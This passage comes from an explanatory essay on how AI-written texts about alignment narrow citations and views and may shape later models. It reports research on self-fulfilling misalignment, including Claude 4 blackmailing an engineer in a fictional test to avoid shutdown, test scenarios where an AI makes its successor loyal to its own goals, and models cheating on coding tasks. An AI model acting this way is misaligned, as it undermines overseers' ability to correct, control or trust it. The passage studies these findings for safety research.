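Here ρ is the correlation between the sources' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. The formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It follows from the fact that averaging estimates tends to cancel out separate errors but not shared ones.

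| Correlation between errors | What 20 sources are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Suppose twenty AI-written explainers each estimate how often a safety technique fails, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Together they carry about as much information as 1.9 independent estimates. Eighty more such explainers would raise that only to 1.98, and no number of them could raise it above 2. One new experiment with unrelated errors would add a full independent estimate, provided that readers gave it the weight it deserved.

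Nobody has measured ρ for AI-written explainers on alignment. Kauk found that models' extinction estimates agree closely, but ρ can't be calculated from that agreement, because working out the errors would require knowing the true risk. The formula also measures something different from D, the effective number of claims, since twenty explainers could make many different claims and still get them all from the same two reports.

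### Papers that add authority but no data

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations behind one medical claim. The claim was that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid, and that this protein injures the muscles. Beta amyloid also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg gathered all 242 English-language papers on the claim in PubMed, a database of medical research, and mapped the 675 citations between them.

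Good Authority's *bias in citation networks* quotes his finding that these contained 220,553 citation paths supporting the claim. A path is a chain of citations from one paper back to another, and the number of paths grows much faster than the number of papers. If there are five generations of three papers, and each paper after the first generation cites all three from the generation before, there are only 36 citations but 243 paths from the newest generation to the oldest. Someone who followed a few of these paths would keep finding support, all of it from the same three original papers.

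Greenberg named three kinds of distortion:

- **Citation bias:** authors neglected papers that refuted or weakened the claim.
- **Amplification:** papers with no data on the claim greatly expanded the apparent support for it.
- **Invention:** authors created support that didn't exist, for example by citing a hypothesis as if it were a fact.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) reports that four of the most authoritative papers came from the same laboratory and that two of those used the same data without citing each other. A reader could easily have counted those two as separate confirmations, but by the formula, two papers with identical errors count as only one.

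*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same distortions in research on an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The analysis started from 51 follow-up studies and the papers they cited. An article questioning whether the operation worked received only two citations, while authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily. The review calls this a "feeding frenzy", so it is not a neutral account. In both networks, the number of citations was a poor guide to the amount of evidence, but this does not prove that the claims were false.

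Almost no encyclopedia article or explainer on alignment contains new data. This is harmless when readers use these texts to find the original research. It becomes amplification when a policy paper cites an explainer as evidence and another explainer then cites the policy paper. AI can write more of these texts for a few dollars a page.

### Claims that come back to support themselves

In circular citation, a claim enters a reference work, outside sources copy it, and editors then cite those sources to support it. In 2008, for example, a student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say as a joke that it was also called the Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers and books repeated the name, and the article later cited a newspaper as evidence for it, as Eric Randall described in the *New Yorker* in 2014. By then some people had started using the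 name, so the invented claim had become partly true.

An invented extinction estimate could spread the same way. Suppose Claude guesses 15% for a page on the Longterm Wiki, a blogger quotes it, and a journalist quotes the blogger. The next time Claude updates the page, it finds the newspaper article and adds it as a source. Every citation would be genuine, but the figure would still be Claude's guess.

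Chatbots have begun to cite Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. Ammon News reports in *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* that GPT-5.2 cited it nine times when the Guardian tested the model with more than a dozen questions. The subjects included pay in an Iranian paramilitary force and the life of the historian Richard Evans.

The Guardian chose those questions, so its tests can't show how common the practice is. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, quoting The Verge, gives a much larger count from early 2026. The marketing software company Ahrefs ran 13.6 million prompts and found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 of ChatGPT's responses, or a little under 2%. AI tools from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity had also started to cite Grokipedia, though it was still a minor source overall.

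ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked it to repeat falsehoods the encyclopedia was already notorious for. Grokipedia did appear in its answers about more obscure subjects, according to TechRound's *Researchers Are Reporting ChatGPT Using Grokipedia Answers*. That pattern would matter for alignment. A question about whether AI might cause extinction has thousands of possible sources, but one about a little-known objection to a safety technique may have only a handful, and an AI-written page could be the easiest to find.

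The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents that includes the entry *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026). According to its summary, which is labeled "AI generated", the citations have led to the spread of misinformation and fabricated sources. The explanation below the summary is more cautious, referring to content that "may contain inaccuracies and biases". Anyone who quoted only the summary would present a possible harm as an established one.

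### Which papers models cite

Famous papers attract more citations partly because they are famous, a pattern sociologists call the Matthew effect. Language models strengthen this effect. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025), researchers removed the references from the introductions of 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements from memory. The suggested references that existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

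A larger study gave similar results in other fields. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o suggest 274,951 references for 10,000 papers. They could match fewer than half of these to real publications. Of the matched references, about 90% were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the human rate.

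Models reproduce famous papers more reliably than obscure ones, so counting only the real suggestions could exaggerate the bias. The researchers tested this by comparing GPT-4o's real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most-cited human references, and the gap remained. The suggestions were about as relevant to each paper's subject as the human choices, so an expert checking them one at a time would see little wrong.

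Both studies made models work from memory, but AI agents can now search for papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which papers models cite when they can see all the candidates. They gathered 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. For each task, a model saw the titles and abstracts of 30 randomly chosen papers and wrote a short text citing at most 10. The researchers replaced the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts so that the models couldn't use these to pick out important papers.

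The eleven models still favoured the same papers. The most-cited tenth received 23.3% to 30.2% of the citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. Depending on the model, 2 to 20 papers received no citations, although each had appeared about 30 times. The preferences of models from different developers had average correlations of 0.63 to 0.70. These figures describe which papers models choose, not the mistakes they make, so they can't be used as ρ. But writers who rely on the same few papers will probably make some of the same mistakes. If ρ were 0.65, twenty explainers would provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones.

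Eight experts did the same task for 53 of the 120 prompts, and their combined choices looked almost random, which doesn't mean that they chose badly. Each expert may have had firm preferences that cancelled out when combined, but this explanation is less convincing because one person completed 41 of the prompts alone. The experts only selected papers, while the models wrote reviews, but the models' choices were just as concentrated when they only had to list papers.

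The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied ones. If they treat alignment research the same way, they could cite general arguments about why AI systems might seek power instead of small experiments on whether particular systems do. Using models from several companies wouldn't remove this shared preference, since even the best mixture kept about 55% of the average model's excess concentration. A longer reference list may help more. In trial runs without the limit of 10, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear favourites.

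How a text cites a source also matters, because a hundred citations that dispute a paper shouldn't count as support for it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to write replacements. Of the human citations, 19% contrasted the cited work with the author's own or disagreed with it, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' citations. When the original sentence was critical, the models kept the criticism in only 35% to 51% of cases and wrote a supportive sentence instead in 12% to 31%.

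The models saw only the sentences on either side of the gap and some details of the paper, so they may not have known that the author disagreed with anyone. Another model judged whether each citation was critical, but human readers broadly confirmed the pattern. Giving GPT-5.1 web search made almost no difference. If AI-written articles on alignment lose criticism at a similar rate, they will produce the citation bias that Greenberg found, even if no one chooses to ignore the critics.

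According to Liu and colleagues, people cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while models did so in less than 2%. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) also describes earlier research that found weaker biases of gender, ethnicity and country in models' recommendations than in human citations. Researchers in AI safety and ethics seldom write papers together, so a model might suggest work on alignment that an author's own circle would never mention, but it would probably suggest the most famous paper from the other camp.

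### AI use and the breadth of science

The best-known evidence that AI narrows research comes from a 2024 paper by Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and found 310,957 whose authors had used AI in their research. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

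As a group, though, the AI papers covered less ground. The researchers used embeddings to measure how widely random batches of papers spread across topics, and the spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Citations were more unequal too, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for other papers. (The coefficient is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper gets them all.)

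Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. That explanation wouldn't apply in the same way to AI-written explainers, because most of the papers in the study used AI to analyse data, often years before chatbots existed. The study also excluded computer science, where much technical work on alignment appears, and couldn't fully establish that AI caused the narrowing. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) cites the result but describes AI's overall effect on scientific creativity as theoretically ambiguous. The study is therefore better evidence that individuals can succeed while their field narrows than that AI-written references narrow a field.

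### The trail of an extinction estimate

Survey figures on extinction show how a number can lose its context as people repeat it. AI Impacts ran an earlier version of Grace and colleagues' survey in 2022, with more than 700 participants. One question asked for the probability that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Only 162 people answered it, and their median answer was 10%. The median answer to a more general question about extinction from AI was 5%.

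In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that the survey had questioned over 700 academics and researchers, and that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems. The figure was real, but the article applied it to everyone surveyed instead of the 162 people who had answered that question. It also left out the question's wording about control and the lower median for the general question.

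When Grace and colleagues repeated the general question in 2023, the median was again 5%, but they still prominently reported the share of researchers who answered at least 10%. After a few retellings, "about half of researchers say at least 10%" can easily become "researchers say 10%". The answers from Kauk's language models also converged on 10%, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. However, no one seems to have traced the figure from newspapers through AI-written explainers to the models.

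Such a search might not end at a clear source. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”* reports that researchers who traced claims about how many doctors die by suicide could not identify a single primary source. Some chains of citations ended in a paper that stated the claim without citing anyone, and others in a paper that didn't appear to contain the claim. Extinction estimates are easier to trace because AI Impacts published its questions and results.

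### When a few sources are enough

Relying on a few sources is often sensible. A source that is right 95% of the time is as reliable as a majority vote among fifteen independent sources that are each right 70% of the time. An explainer has limited space, and one large, careful survey serves its readers better than a dozen casual polls. If every article on researchers' extinction estimates cites Grace and colleagues, the reason may be that nobody has run a better survey.

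Citations can also concentrate on a few sources because the evidence supports them. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* found that prominent climate scientists have far more citation authority than prominent contrarians. A reference work that treated the two groups as equals would mislead its readers. In climate science, however, many teams have measured the same warming with different instruments. Judging by Navaie's pilot study, alignment seems to have fewer checks of this kind, so a famous result may never have been repeated.

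People can also converge too soon when they share all their evidence. Zollman (2007) studied this with computer simulations in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. For example, doctors might be choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each uses whichever seems better so far and tells colleagues the results. If the first few patients on the new treatment do badly by chance, doctors who hear about it at once may all give it up, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake.

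If news travels more slowly, some doctors keep using the new treatment long enough for its advantage to show. Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, although it takes longer to reach an answer. If every alignment researcher consulted the same AI-written encyclopedia, they would all hear about an early failure at the same time, which would tend to make the field quicker to reach an answer but less reliable.

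Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) later showed, in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, that this benefit disappears under many other model assumptions, and called reducing contact between researchers "a robustly poor recommendation". The abstract of the published version makes the same criticism without that phrase. According to a summary quoted in *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), the benefit appears only for hard problems, where the better option is difficult to tell from the worse one.

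Some alignment problems are probably hard in this sense. Suppose a new technique reduces deceptive answers from 12% to 10%, and researchers test the old and new versions 100 times each. The new technique would look worse in nearly 30% of comparisons, and a discouraging first result could easily end work on it. If it reduced deceptive answers to 2%, it would look worse less than 1% of the time, and sharing the result quickly would do little harm. Slower sharing would also delay warnings, such as news that a technique already in use had stopped working.

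## What do later models learn from AI-written text about AI?

AI-written text about AI could narrow the range of opinions about alignment that later models learn, and it could also lead them to behave the way it describes AI systems behaving. Either effect can occur without the other. A model could write a fair article on every theory of AI deception and be honest with its users, and a model that had never read about deception could still deceive them.

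The evidence on later models' behaviour is more direct than the evidence on their opinions, which comes mostly from mathematical models and studies of subjects other than AI. In one experiment, training on extra documents about well-behaved AI cut a small model's rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%, but a follow-up with a more advanced model found little effect in realistic tests.

### How training on generated text loses rare views

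In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when developers train each new model on the output of the previous one. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reprints one of their examples, in which a small model continued a passage about medieval church towers. The first version wrote about churches but muddled the dates. After nine rounds of training on generated text, the model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

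*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of error that build up over the generations. A limited sample leaves things out, a model can't represent every pattern in its data, and training doesn't find the best version of the model. For opinions, the first is the easiest to follow:

1. A model writes a set of documents about alignment. On average, k of them would mention a particular objection.
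2. By chance, sometimes none of them does. The probability of this is about e^(−k).
3. The next model trains only on these documents, so it never meets the objection and can't pass it on.

The objection disappears 37% of the time if k is 1, 5% of the time if k is 3, and less than once in 20,000 times if k is 10. The idea that AI could cause extinction is therefore very unlikely to disappear, while an objection from two or three forum posts could vanish in a single generation. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output settles into a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data.

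Chance isn't the only cause, because models also tend to give common answers more than their share. Suppose that 10% of human texts on alignment take some minority view, and that each model expresses it half as often as its training text did. If developers use no more human text, the view's share falls to 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on towards zero. If a fraction h of each new training set is fresh human text, a share of s percent becomes

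next s = 10h + (1 − h)s / 2

and eventually settles at 20h / (1 + h) percent.

| Human text in each training set | Where the view's share settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 9.5% |

In this invented example, a little human text stops the view from disappearing but leaves it very rare. Research on model collapse has reached a similar conclusion. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to the first warnings by showing that collapse isn't inevitable if developers add generated data to the human data instead of replacing it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) accepts that enough human data prevents collapse, but reports that small, fixed proportions don't. Researchers haven't settled how much human data is enough.

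Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Some researchers use "collapse" to mean that a model becomes useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it to mean that a model does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model that collapsed in the second sense could still write fluent, accurate articles that leave out a few objections.

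The remedies also depend on knowing which text people wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the usual remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the text, or has labels. A developer who collects web pages about alignment often meets none of these conditions. Developers also generate training text on purpose, with tools such as NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). Earlier research cited in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) found that repeatedly training a model on its own answers can improve its performance while progressively reducing the variety of its output. Rising test scores therefore don't show that a model has kept rare arguments.

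### When people repeat what models write

The table assumes that human text keeps its variety, but people can take their ideas from a model and write the text themselves, like the official who built a policy around a chatbot's list of risks. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that software that detects AI text wouldn't flag such writing, so developers couldn't use it to filter that writing out. Direct copying may still be limited in some important sources. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates that language models have affected about 1% of Wikipedia in certain categories, though that estimate would probably also miss borrowed ideas.

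Peterson built a mathematical model in which people choose between cheap AI-generated knowledge and more expensive research. He represents everything worth knowing as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people each choose traditional research, AI or neither. Traditional research draws an idea from the whole curve, while AI draws only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average in Peterson's main version. The 100 most recent ideas make up public knowledge, and people earn more when their idea brings public knowledge closer to the truth.

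People in the model can see which source has been more useful recently, so they have some reason to seek out neglected ideas. But every ten rounds a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge covers the full range of what there is to know. Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Price of AI compared with traditional research | Distance from the truth after nine generations |
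|---|---|
| The same | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

Public knowledge ends up more than twice as far from the truth with a 20% discount and more than four times as far with a 50% discount. The paper gives the second ratio as 3.2, which doesn't match the distances it reports. The damage is smaller when people learn quickly which source is worth more. Without new generations, the tails still shrink, but the loss doesn't get worse over time.

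The size of the effect depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. A cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations removes over 40% of the curve, and when Peterson moved it to two standard deviations, the effect almost disappeared. Kim and colleagues' essays suggest that models may be closer to the milder case when a prompt asks for varied arguments. Peterson also defines the truth as the whole curve, so every rare idea in his model is worth keeping, whereas some rare ideas in the alignment debate are wrong.

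Economists have since produced their own version. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model decisions that need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. In their model, AI changes people's incentives to learn, which changes what the community knows later. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of this kind of model, accepts that the risk is real but objects that the result depends on how much less effort people make when AI helps them, which hasn't been measured. It also doubts the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. If an AI can find a new flaw in a safety technique, it adds to the range of arguments instead of only repeating them.

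### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and models can make each other confident in a false belief. Models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people, and then learn from the people they have influenced. Users treat the model as an independent source, and developers treat users' opinions as independent too, so both count the same evidence again in every round.

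In their mathematical version, N − 1 people each keep making noisy observations of some unknown quantity. One AI system, which has no evidence of its own, combines their beliefs and reports the result back to them. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own beliefs. The outcome depends on

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

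If this product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the group is certain to settle on something false, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 people and weights of 0.1, the product is exactly 1. With weights of 0.2, it is 4, so the group settles on something false even though everyone discounts everyone else by 80%.

The threshold is easy to cross partly because the model leaves out things that work against lock-in. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking, AI abilities that don't come from people, and the tendency to trust each member of a large group less. A simulation by Collins and colleagues, described in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, suggests that checking could matter a lot. Access to an AI system brought the simulated population no lasting benefit until people could override the AI when copying it had failed and learn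 for themselves instead.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all played by the small model GPT-4.1 nano, held opinions on four contentious Reddit posts. An "authority", played by the same model, read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the agents then updated their own. After 200 rounds, the agents had converged near one extreme, even when they had started evenly split. Copies of one model, instructed to trust an authority, will probably agree more easily than people do, so the simulation shows how lock-in might work but not how likely it is.

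The study's evidence from real users is mixed. It covers 837,989 conversations from a year of people using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website, and measures the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' own messages. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

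The researchers say they aren't certain what caused the drops. A new version might have attracted different tasks, and what people ask a chatbot about is a poor guide to what they believe. None of this work tested opinions on alignment. The hypothesis would be more concerning for alignment than for chemistry, because researchers can't directly observe the long-run outcome and so have less new evidence to correct a shared mistake.

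### Can a few Wikipedia editors influence a model?

Reference works could affect later models more than their length suggests, because developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who had made 125 edits adding sourced material on animal welfare to 115 articles on subjects such as restaurant chains and politicians.

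The first experiment compared 36 of the group's sections with 36 other sections from the same articles. For each question, the researchers calculated which sections would change a model in the way most relevant to answering it. In the second experiment, they trained a smaller model on 118 of the group's sections and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia, then estimated how much worse it would handle each question if they removed any one document. They repeated this with five different training orders.

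| | Questions on animal welfare | Other questions about the same organizations and people | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share of the five most relevant sections | 68.0% | 51.7% | 50% |
| Group's sections among the ten most influential documents | 10, every time | 4 to 6 | 5 |

For the third experiment, Brazilek and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller model on the group's sections and another on the random text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next word or word fragment. On animal welfare text, it was 8.4 for the first copy, 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model. The abstract describes the test text as held out from training, but the methods section describes a test on the sections used for training, so memorization may partly explain the first copy's lower score.

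These results show that models learn about animal welfare from text about animal welfare. No experiment compared the group's edits with other text on the subject, so the results don't show that models learned anything from the edits that they wouldn't have learned from other text. The tests also measured how well a model predicts text, not how a chatbot responds to users. Two authors belong to organizations that promote animal welfare, including the group they studied.

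Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model, since developers repeat Wikipedia's text and other sources contain the same facts. But in two of their experiments, the group's sections made up half or all of the training text. A leading model might train on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Even if each of the 118 sections ran to 1,000 tokens and the developer included them nine times, they would make up only about one in every 14 million tokens. They could still influence answers about a little-known subject, but nobody has measured by how much.

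The kind of writing may matter as well as the amount. The most influential edits contained specific commitments, organizations and dates, while brief statements of a politician's position had little influence. In a companion study, *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) found that confident claims and moral vocabulary strengthened the same small model's preference for animal welfare, while hedged language weakened it. If the same applies to alignment, an overconfident explainer could influence later models more than a careful one. Wikipedia's sentence that the risks "remain debated" is also less likely to influence them than a named experiment that provides evidence against those risks.

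### Does text about bad AI make AI behave badly?

The second worry is called self-fulfilling misalignment. A model learns from its training text how AI systems usually behave. If most of that text describes scheming machines, the model may scheme too when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of this worry.

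The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens across pretraining and midtraining. One was trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a list of forbidden terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with fiction about hostile machines. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% generated documents added, in which AI systems behaved badly in one case and well in the other. These documents were news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, stories and film summaries. The team behind AISafety.info helped provide the labelled collection of AI safety literature used in the project.

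The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from texts on AI safety. In one, based on the forecast *AI 2027*, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. Of the scenarios, 2,671 were based on articles, and the generated documents covered similar situations. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would carry over to them.

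| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a far larger effect than the bad ones, whose effect didn't extend to the textbook scenarios. Random choices would score 50%, so neither 45% nor 51% suggests a strong leaning towards misbehaviour. The clearest finding is that examples of good behaviour gave the model a preference for behaving well, which it had mostly lacked.

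Tice and colleagues then put all four versions through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time in the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about aligned AI. The version trained on text about misaligned AI fell between the two, behaving better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

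Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well and used a tenth as much generated text. It also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

The experiment has limits. It used a small model and trained each version only once. It tested the model by having it choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The post-training was simple, and its safety examples dealt mostly with harmful user requests, not with AI systems that seek power.

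Quantity also matters for reference works. The generated documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens. A wiki with a thousand pages of 2,000 tokens each would supply 2 million, less than a two-thousandth as much. An encyclopedia article that reports a dispute about AI deception is also quite different from a story in which an AI deceives someone.

### Does later training matter more?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeated part of the experiment with a more advanced model, about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. None had safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect.

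The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the differences were smaller. In conversation tests, the copy trained on text about aligned AI and the copy trained on text about misaligned AI behaved about equally well on most measures, and at least as well as the third copy. The copies' averages didn't differ significantly in tests where they carried out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating.

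One explanation OpenAI offers is that any document about alignment makes the subject more noticeable to a model, however the AI in it behaves. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and notes that the documents may have been too few or come too late in training.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has argued that post-training matters more than what a model reads in pretraining. Some readers had told the group that its scenario might help cause the behaviour it warned about. Its reply, *Against misalignment as self fulfilling*, argues that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from fiction. It discusses an experiment in which documents about Claude cheating on tasks made Claude more likely to cheat, but even simple post-training removed most of that tendency. It also calls any single scenario "a drop in the ocean" of text about AI.

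A commenter on that post said that a model may imitate characters from its training text when it meets a situation that post-training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this from Anthropic. In a fictional test, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this to safety training that consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered cases where the model acts on its own. In a related test, Claude behaved much worse when the story gave the AI another name, as if its good conduct were tied to the character "Claude". The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as tracing the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

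Training on generated documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind survived further training. But training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas cut the average rate across three similar tests from 22% to almost zero. The study therefore gives some support to both sides, since text from early training affects a model's behavior where later training leaves a gap, and better later training can fill much of it.

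It isn't clear why Anthropic's documents had a lasting effect and OpenAI's didn't. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour and described a particular AI's character, which may be easier for a model to apply in new situations. Google DeepMind's results fall in between. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that documents about Gemini's good qualities improved its behaviour on most tests but not all, and only after weeks of failed attempts. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies self-fulfilling misalignment, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

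### What happens to serious criticism?

These findings suggest that a developer could make a model safer by training it on more reassuring text about AI and less alarming text. But the alarming text includes much of the serious criticism, such as experiments in which models deceive their testers, arguments that current methods will fail, and proposals to stop development. A later model trained on little of this text could behave better but write a worse encyclopedia article on alignment. The companies that choose the training text also have a commercial reason to prefer the reassuring kind.

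Filtering training data is the greatest threat to the range of views that later models learn. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and removed general discussion of AI along with the frightening parts, so it would have removed optimists' arguments too. A model trained this way could describe the debate only by retrieving documents. A filter that removed only pessimistic text might be worse, because the one-sided debate it left would look complete. If eight of the twenty positions in the earlier example involve AI systems pursuing goals of their own, the remaining twelve could easily look like a consensus. Removing only fiction would narrow the range of views far less.

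The case is stronger for filtering out detailed discussions of security measures. Alek Westover of the nonprofit Redwood Research argues in Transformer that models that hadn't read them would have to work out for themselves how to get around the measures. This filtering would still limit what models could explain about AI safety, but they would lack technical detail more than knowledge of people's opinions.

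Adding documents doesn't remove the criticism, but it changes the proportions of the text. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the added documents would amount to roughly a tenth of the text that the filter counted as being about AI. If 20 positions had equal shares of that text and every added document supported the same one, the effective number of positions, D, would fall only from 20 to about 18.7. This assumes that the model learns each position in proportion to its share of the text.

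However, a model can learn more from repeated patterns than those proportions suggest. Google DeepMind once tried to teach a model to ask for clarification when a question was vague, and it began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". In the team's early documents about Gemini, a character would often criticize the model and then realize that the model had been right. The team removed this pattern because it seemed to send a confused message. In text about alignment, the same pattern could also teach a later model that critics of AI are always mistaken.

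What a model reads can change its values as well as its knowledge. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical later training adopted different values depending on which documents they had read first. Reassuring documents can still discuss the danger. Many of Tice and colleagues' examples of good behavior describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it, with the reasons. A model trained on them learns both what could go wrong and what a well-behaved system would do about it. This approach suits a fair encyclopedia article far better than deleting the subject.

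Labelling would keep every argument in the training text. In the version that Transformer describes, developers mark stories about AI as good or bad, and the model learns not to imitate the bad ones. Unlike filtering, this method doesn't depend on finding nearly every example, because the model can also recognize similar stories that nobody labelled. That generalization could be a problem if someone labels a research paper that predicts deception as "bad". The model might then learn to discount the paper's argument as well as avoid the behaviour, and to discount similar papers too. Labels such as "fiction", "forecast" and "experiment" would reduce this risk, because they describe a text without judging its conclusion.

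Developers could also keep some knowledge in a separate part of the model. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes modules that a developer can switch on or off to control what a model knows. The method is meant for knowledge with dangerous uses, but a developer could perhaps switch on knowledge of criticism of AI for a model that writes reference articles and switch it off for one that runs a company's computers.

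The AI Futures Project thinks that if the problem proves real, developers should change their training data and writers should keep discussing misalignment. People could still read those discussions, but the changed data could alter what models tell them about alignment. None of the studies of good and bad documents reports whether such documents change the arguments a model gives when asked about AI risk. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could ask each version Kauk's question about extinction, or have it write an article on alignment and count the positions the article covers.

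## Can AI-written references be made to widen the range of views?

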